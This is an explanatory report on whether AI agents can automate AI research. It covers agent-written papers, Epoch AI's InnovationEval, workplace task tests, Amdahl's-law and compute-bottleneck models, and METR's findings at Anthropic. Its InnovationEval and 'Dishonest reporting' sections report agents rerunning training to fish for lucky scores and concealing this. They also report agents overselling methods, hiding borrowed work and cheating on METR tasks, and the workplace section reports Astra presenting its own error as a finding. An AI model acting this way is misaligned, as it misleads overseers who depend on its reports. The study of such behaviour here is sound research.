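The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. The Personas agent measured how cheerful or verbose a model had become mainly by counting words typical of each trait. It had trained the model on text full of such words, so a high count might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The agent had also chosen its five traits by hand, and the results didn't hold up when it expanded the set to ten.

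The TabPFN agent made a similar mistake. It tested six signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from experience that the signals it tried don't work, so the agent's results were probably right. But he called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that didn't use the model's inner workings. Nguyen thought this alarm copied earlier methods, and on real data it scored 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5.

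Criticism didn't help much, because the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never accepted a draft. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, including that six failed signals don't rule out others, but it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

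The agents also did not start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left to look for a seventh, but it decided to argue that the alarm was impossible and kept to that plan until the end. The task may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

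Both agents also used their time and money badly. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but settled on the first after five hours because the early results looked good. It left nearly two-thirds of its model budget unspent, and the TabPFN agent left 59%. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour. Agents learned from human writing, but unlike a person they can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

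Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions over the days. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had a credit for one review from the best outside tool, but one agent never used it.

### A second model, and doubts about the study

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the draft and a program set the agent working again.

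This fixed the underspending but not the poor planning. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before testing its best candidate on a larger scale, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It ended up with another negative finding supported by too little evidence. Sol did improve on Opus in one way, by finding data that had really changed over time or place, whereas Opus had mostly altered its data artificially.

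The study had only five runs, two of them pilots, and covered two papers. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and had reason to prefer their own approach. Africa remarked in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which wouldn't have mattered to a reviewer who had never worked on the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, but they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that has since become public.

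Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because the worst flaws are easy for others to check. Anyone can see that a word list is a poor measure of cheerfulness in a model trained on those words, and the agents' own reviewer also complained about it. The small sample is a bigger problem, because two papers show that agents can fail in this way but not how often they do.

### Rediscovering a training method

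Another way to test open-ended research is to give the agent a scored goal and let it invent the method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which does this. The agent must devise a new way of training models, carry it out, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Its target is the improvement that human researchers achieved in a recent paper.

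That paper introduced SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each got 3,000 chip-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Owen and Bye calculated what share of SDPO's improvement over that method each agent matched.

On a generous reading, Sol's method matched 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But Sol's method made training much slower, so a fair comparison has to give it and SDPO the same amount of time. Suppose, for illustration, that the existing method scores 50 and SDPO scores 70. A method that eventually reaches 57 has matched seven of the 20 points, or 35%. But if it trains slowly, it may have reached only 53 by the time SDPO's training ends, which is three of the 20 points, or 15%.

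Sol's share fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar times and counted only gains within the task's scope. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, contrary to the claim in its report. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have contributed to this failure. But the same model did best in Prime Intellect's speedrun test, so the limits can't have been very strict for every kind of research.

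Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they ran out of improvements, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. The logs show both agents knew that picking the luckiest scores would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

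The reports also oversold the methods. Both described in detail mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had based their methods on. None of this was strictly false, but it would have badly misled anyone who relied on the reports.

#### When the models knew the answer

By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its report didn't mention this, though it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts did as well as the original.

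These failures reveal more about AI's weaknesses than the first test does. Epoch AI picked SDPO because it had worked, and most human researchers would probably also fail to invent something equally good with 3,000 chip-hours. But a researcher who already knows that a method works has good reason to suspect a bug when the results are bad. Fable 5.1 evidently remembered the method and still gave up after a few bad results.

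InnovationEval has covered only one method so far. The second part of the test also needs a human comparison, because papers leave out details, which can make published results hard for people to reproduce too.

### The everyday work of a research group

Epoch AI has also tried to get AI to do the jobs of its own staff. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first attempt, by researcher Anson Ho in February 2026. The best agents of the time failed every task, but Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

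In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the output against a list of requirements they would expect an employee to meet. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because Epoch AI would reject such work or send it back for revision.

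The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In research, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set too low a limit on how much text they could use, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own mistake had caused them.

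Epoch AI tested six models again in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by reviewing their own work. But two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

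Epoch AI studies trends in AI and doesn't build frontier models, so these tasks are only indirect evidence about AI research. Their advantage over the other two tests is that nobody invented them to be hard for AI.

### Causes of the failures

Some of these failures could weaken the single-threshold argument more than others. A company might replace a weak scaffold within weeks, but if agents lack an ability that all difficult work requires, the critics are right that AI research needs something close to general intelligence. The table gives the most likely main cause of each failure, though the evidence allows other explanations.

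| Failure | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the page limit, forgetting the review credit | Weak scaffold |
| Spending far too little, or spending everything too soon | Too little training on long projects |
| Answering criticism with caveats, never starting again | Too little training on long projects, and perhaps a missing general ability |
| Treating a weak test as decisive | Missing general ability |
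| Concealing lucky reruns and borrowed methods | Dishonest reporting |

#### The scaffold

One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argued that the scaffold caused much of what went wrong. On this view, sticking to a goal for days, budgeting, and deciding when work is good enough all depend on how people set up the agent as well as on the model. Before the runs, 11 of the 12 collaborators thought that a stronger scaffold would or might prevent a failure.

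A better scaffold could very plausibly fix the simpler mistakes. A few lines of code could count a paper's pages and reject it if it had ten. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a helper agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. A stricter scaffold would have made the agents wait the full 48 hours.

But a program that makes an agent keep exploring can't make it explore well. The agents already had tools for starting over, including helper agents with no memory of the failed approaches, but rarely used them that way. Memory loss doesn't seem to explain the poor results either. A bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart from its notes 14 times and the Personas agent five times, yet both papers had the same kinds of flaws.

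Other scaffolds haven't solved the problem. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve their scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example. *ResearchGym*, an earlier test on real research problems, found that an agent running on GPT-5 was impatient, managed its time badly and relied on weak hypotheses. The agent improved on existing methods in only one of 15 attempts. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as scaffolds were similarly unreliable.

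#### Too little training on long projects

An agent may know how to do good research and still not have learned to apply that knowledge over several days. The best evidence is that the agents' own reviewer, also an AI, noticed most of the important flaws. It told the Personas agent that its traits were hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case", but the agent didn't act on the criticism.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that companies could use such reviews in training by rewarding agents for work that the reviewer rates highly. This might also teach agents when to abandon an approach. Agents have little chance to learn what to do after two days without progress from problems that take an hour.

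However, nobody knows whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been just as accurate. The actual reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving "weak rejects" to papers that the human reviewers rejected outright. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, which the agents then cited in their final reports. Training on reviews like those could teach an agent to please the reviewer.

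Poor pacing is easier to explain as a lack of training. Opus left most of its budget unused, while Sol used all of it too soon. Neither mistake requires a deep lack of intelligence, and both give a company a clear signal to train on. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar problem in PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train small models. People had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

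#### Dishonest reporting

The InnovationEval logs contain the best evidence that agents knowingly mislead people. Both agents recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores, repeated them anyway, and played this down or left it out of their reports. Sol had behaved similarly before. In June, METR (2026) had to discard so many of Sol's attempts for cheating that it had no data for several long tasks. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

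Yet Sol behaved well in the shadow evaluation. It wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result when it could have invented a positive one. Opus did too. The Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases of helper agents misreporting results, but the main agent caught them all.

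The difference may lie in the tasks. InnovationEval gave agents a number to raise, whereas agents writing a paper could honestly report that nothing had worked. If that explains the difference, agents may be most likely to cheat on the kind of work companies have trained them on most heavily. Owen and Bye are more cautious, and say the reruns could reflect deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour.

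Dishonesty isn't the main reason the research was poor, because very little was left once Owen and Bye corrected for it. But it makes agents less useful, since a person has to check everything the agents report. It could also hold back the research, because an agent that can get a better score by repeating a run has less reason to look for a better idea.

#### Judging what the evidence shows

The best argument that agents lack a general ability is that agents with different models, tasks and scaffolds made the same mistake. They accepted the result of a weak test without checking whether the test was at fault. The TabPFN agent ruled out a whole class of solutions after six failures, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own text limit for a discovery, and Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that was known to work.

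People need the same ability in most skilled work. When a patient doesn't respond to a drug, a good doctor considers whether the diagnosis is wrong, the dose is too low or the patient isn't taking the drug. An AI that could do this reliably would be better at medicine and law as well as AI research. If this is what agents lack, AI research depends on one of the hardest parts of general intelligence.

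Kirgis and colleagues link the agents' lack of creative problem-solving to a wider weakness in language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. They also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times without improving, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

General abilities can still be trainable. In most of their runs in Prime Intellect's test, agents measured how much results vary by chance, so they can be careful in some settings. Small models trained on thousands of results have also learned to predict which research ideas will work. A company might teach agents to doubt their own experiments by planting faults in some of those experiments and rewarding the agents that noticed. It is uncertain whether that habit would carry over to a new kind of experiment.

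Kirgis and colleagues disagree about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they reasoned badly or became too attached to their first conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan add that it isn't yet clear how much frontier AI progress depends on open-ended research. They expect agents to speed up narrow, checkable work, such as making models more efficient, but doubt that this would lead to explosive progress.

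### How fast the scores are rising

Only Epoch AI's work tests allow much comparison between generations of models. In February, AI failed everything Ho tried. By October, it could make a basic chart well enough that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and began using AI for it. Fable 5.1 then scored 65% on the remaining tasks, and Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable 5.2 closed about half of the gap to 100% in a month.

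Extending that line to 100% would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements first, and a task isn't automated until the output meets nearly all of its requirements. Fable 5.2 still didn't reach the employee standard on any task.

The other two tests provide less evidence on whether newer models do better. In the shadow evaluations, pilot runs without extended reasoning produced much worse papers than the final runs, but both used the same model. InnovationEval's highest score came from a model that had probably memorised the answer, so that score doesn't show that newer models are better at inventing methods. However, Owen and Bye think current models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

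Progress also differs between companies. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Fable 5.2 later scored 174, a record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But on the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor in October and 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

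Two models can therefore score about the same on benchmarks but perform very differently on real work. With so few tasks, part of the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the models differ in something that benchmarks hardly measure, such as how their makers trained them to handle long, loosely defined jobs. That would support the single-threshold argument, because companies could then improve research ability without first making their models better at everything.

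## How tasks that only humans can do limit the overall speed

AI agents now do much of the engineering in AI research but still fail at the open-ended parts, so people have to do those. However fast the agents become, a project takes at least as long as the human part of it. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about machines with several processors, and his formula shows how much the remaining human work limits the overall speed.

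### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of that work 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9 hours, but the other ten don't change. The project now takes 10.9 hours, which is about nine times faster.

For the general rule, set the original time at 1. Let *p* be the share of that time spent on work AI can speed up, and let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds it up. The untouched work still takes 1 − *p* and the rest takes *p*/*s*, so

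overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the overall speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can do only half the work and is already fast, making it ten times faster barely increases the overall speed. Extending it to the last few tasks helps far more, because going from 90% to 99% of the work raises the maximum overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

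The formula shows why a tool that greatly speeds up one task can have only a modest effect on the whole job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, gives the example of a job in which drafting takes a fifth of the time. A tool that drafts 20 times faster would make the whole job only 1.235 times faster. Anthropic regards its shortage of human code reviewers as a case of Amdahl's law, and says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

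People can easily misjudge *p* by watching researchers who already use AI. In the 100-hour project, the researcher spends ten of the 10.9 hours, or 92% of the time, on work that AI can't do. Someone who timed only the AI-assisted work might conclude that AI can do just 8% of the research.

### Where the formula breaks down

Amdahl's formula assumes that the human share is fixed, that tasks happen one after another, and that nobody can drop a task or do it differently.

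The share of work that only humans can do is likely to shrink as AI improves, and each time it halves, the maximum speedup doubles. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that whenever AI's time horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that previously only humans could do. Two doublings would cut a human share of 10% to 1.6% and raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to about 62 times. But the estimate assumes that AI masters tasks in order of length. Deciding whether an experiment is a fair test may take a person an hour and still be harder for AI than two days of coding, so the human share will probably shrink more slowly than the estimate implies.

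Projects can also overlap. While agents build one, the researcher can plan the next. With enough agents, the researcher could start a new 100-hour project every ten hours, even if the agents worked no faster than people. Each project would still take 100 hours, but ten times as many would get done as when running them one at a time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this to Gustafson's law, a reply to Amdahl based on the observation that people often use extra processors to solve more problems rather than to solve one problem faster. Overlapping projects works for a company with many separate ideas to test, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

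Splitting up work also adds overhead that Amdahl's formula leaves out. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes tests in which agents received their tasks in advance, so they didn't have to negotiate over who did what. Their speed-ups still fell well short of the formula's upper limit, even on work that was easy to divide.

Companies can also replace some human work with automated testing and review. A researcher might spend two days choosing the best of 20 ideas, whereas agents with enough compute and a clear way to score the results could test all 20 on small models. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

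#### When researchers change jobs

Suppose 90 of a company's 100 researchers build experiments and the other ten decide which to build. AI then takes over all the building. If the 90 builders start choosing experiments, and are as good at it as the original ten, the company can direct ten times as much research, which is Amdahl's ceiling for *p* = 0.9. The formula assumes that people can switch tasks this way, because a single researcher who saves time on building can spend it on choosing.

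If the builders are bad at choosing, the original ten still limit the overall speed, and the company gains very little from faster building. Real companies are probably somewhere in between. Lambert found that frontier companies struggle to enlarge their core teams, so their maximum speedup may be below Amdahl's ceiling.

### Weak links

The examples so far have assumed fixed proportions, so a company with ten times as many well-built experiments but no more judgment makes no more progress. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. When σ is 0, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames for bicycles. When σ is between 0 and 1, each input is essential, but plenty of one can partly make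 up for a shortage of the other.

Tadepalli applies this to the tasks within AI research. The usual economic models treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead assumes that research needs every task, and that people move to whatever AI can't do. If AI labour is unlimited, the most that research can speed up is

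1 ÷ (1 − *p*)^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0, the ceiling is the one given by Amdahl's law. When σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the ceiling for *p* = 0.9 rises from a 10-fold speedup to about 370-fold. Reaching it would take a huge number of AI researchers, but AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff would already speed research up about 68-fold.

Nobody has measured σ for research tasks, and Tadepalli's central value comes from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy. Plausible values of σ run from 0 to 0.83, which puts the ceiling for *p* = 0.9 anywhere from 10 to more than 700,000. This range is too wide to predict how much the last tenth of the work will slow research. In the formula, Amdahl's law gives the lowest ceiling within this range, as long as people can move to the remaining tasks.

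The model adapts one published in 2019 by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who used it to study whether AI could make economic growth explosive. According to Tadepalli, they emphasised that this would require full automation, because rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain overall growth while other essential tasks lag behind. The lagging tasks also take up a growing share of costs as everything else gets cheaper, which economists call the Baumol effect.

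Charles Jones calls the lagging tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert matrices (a standard calculation) extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth won't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti found that in key parts of the US economy, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The main benefit of automating a task therefore comes from the machines' faster improvement afterward, and it takes years to build up.

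These findings apply less directly to AI research, because a whole economy includes building sites and hospitals, and its machines improve far more slowly than AI does. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

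Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion for AI research alone, even though people always keep some tasks in that model. Progress keeps accelerating if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks and AI gets cheaper to run, both fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. In 80% of them, the cost of running AI was the tighter limit, because a company with fixed compute soon runs out of AI labour to spread over its newly automated tasks. If the model is right, human-only tasks may be the smaller obstacle. But it relies on the doubtful assumption that AI masters shorter tasks before longer ones, and it leaves out the compute that experiments need.

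### Compute as the scarce input

Even if AI could do every task, researchers would still have to run experiments. Sceptics of a rapid feedback loop argue that a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon find compute holding it back, however many AI researchers it had. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula:

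speed of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, each as a multiple of its present level. The two halves give them equal weight, which is a simplification. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Adding more labour then does almost nothing, and if compute stays at its present level, the speed can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

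| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the rows differ by less than a factor of two. The dispute over σ is therefore mostly about what happens once AI labour is at least a thousand times human labour.

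Epoch AI suggested using an estimate of about 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies that progress could never be more than about six times faster than it is now. Others have since looked for evidence from AI companies.

#### Two estimates that disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the figures give σ = 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute and that there is no ceiling.

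But models also grew, and an experiment that was large in 2016 would be tiny now. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried counting near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the training run of a leading model. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages, and the resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

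The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, with some salaries taken from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant but not a third, the estimates would be the same, but if it changed over the years, both could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a constant fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

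*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu both worked on, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

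#### Forethought's replies

Forethought thinks the estimates from manufacturing overstate the importance of compute. If the ceiling were six, trillions of superintelligent researchers put to work today could make progress only six times faster. Forethought finds this hard to believe, because these researchers could invent better methods, stop unpromising experiments early and learn more from small ones. A washing-machine factory has few such options. This is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could insist that the ceiling is low.

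The older estimates are also a poor guide to such extreme cases because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited by Forethought, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

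Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with fixed compute can run more of them. Sceptics answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and these need more compute as frontier models grow, which cancels the reduction. Forethought responded to this objection before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. It pointed out that training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the preceding ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments had fallen, yet algorithms had kept improving.

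That is a good reason to doubt that σ is close to 0. It doesn't show that algorithms would improve as quickly on fixed compute, because the larger runs may have made some of the improvements possible. Tadepalli cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In that analysis, a factor of 2,700 comes from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute, and only about 2.6 comes from changes that help equally at every scale.

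Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would matter little in the early stages of a feedback loop but could slow the later ones. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, have the same effect as 100,000 times more training compute. Its earlier model of the feedback loop assumed σ = 1, which it now considers a bit too optimistic.

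#### Steps that take time

A company with plenty of chips can still be short of time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find a possible improvement, make it, test it and usually repeat the process. Some of the calculations in training a model likewise need the results of earlier ones, so more chips let a company train more models at once, but each still takes time.

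A very large group of AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Better tools for dividing and combining research would let a company use more researchers, but the company has to develop those tools first. If the tools improve as fast as AI labour grows, the feedback loop runs as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, the loop might take longer to accelerate or raise the rate of progress once and then stop accelerating.

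### Short timelines without full automation

Progress can still be very fast even if all these limits hold. Suppose that by 2030 AI does 90% of AI research almost instantly, and that people would need ten more years to reach general intelligence without its help. If progress becomes ten times faster, those ten years shrink to one, and general intelligence arrives in 2031 without AI first having to master the last tenth of the work.

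Proponents of the single-threshold argument can therefore accept that fully automating AI research requires near-general intelligence and still expect general intelligence soon, because AI with fewer abilities could help complete the remaining work sooner, including the hardest parts of research. But they would have to give up the idea of a single threshold, since timelines would depend on how much of the research AI does each year.

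But the tenfold gain in this example is a labour uplift, and the progress speed-up would be smaller if compute grew no faster than it otherwise would. Under the formula for compute and labour, ten times the labour speeds progress up by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2, depending on σ. The ten years would then shrink to between three and five and a half, and general intelligence would arrive between 2033 and 2035. Even with σ = 1, a tenfold progress speed-up would take 100 times the labour. Aschenbrenner guesses that AI able to do more than 90% of the research would speed progress up by a factor of 3 or more, which is near the top of the 1.8 to 3.2 range.

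Forecasters have been even more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Even in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, they put the chance at 18%.

A twofold or threefold speed-up could grow if it feeds back into better AI. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's index of general capability to work out how strong that feedback has to be. Raising a model's score on the index by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. In the past, research effort has had to grow about as fast as efficiency, so each point has to make research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents appeared,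 and that this figure is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Partial automation could also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, training still takes half as much compute as before, and the gains stop until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs.

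The choice of *p* is the weakest part of the fallback argument. Anthropic puts setting the direction of research at a single-digit percentage of the work, which implies a ceiling on the labour uplift of between 11 and 100. But this percentage describes present work at one company. Estimating timelines requires a different figure, the share of the remaining time until general intelligence that depends on work only people can do. Suppose that, without AI, five of the ten remaining years would go on routine improvements and the other five on waiting for somebody to think of a new method. AI that did all the routine work instantly would save only five years, even if thinking of the method took less than 1% of researchers' hours.

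## How much AI already speeds up research at AI companies

AI agents are already speeding up AI research, even though they fail at open-ended research and people choose the direction of the work. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and thought AI was probably the main cause. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

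### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models during the work.

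The team also saw the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of the newer internal models made a lasting change in pace look more likely.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

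The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The index puts models and tasks on a single scale, so a model's gain depends on how far apart the index places the tasks it has newly mastered. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the tasks' difficulty, and that METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

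The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump might come from a single larger model and never happen again.

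METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace seen between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR said it had no decisive evidence on this point.

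If AI is responsible for 80% of a 90% increase in pace, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Readers can examine the index scores, but not most of the evidence about what caused them. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

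These are reasons for caution, but they don't suggest that METR was looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### The companies' own figures

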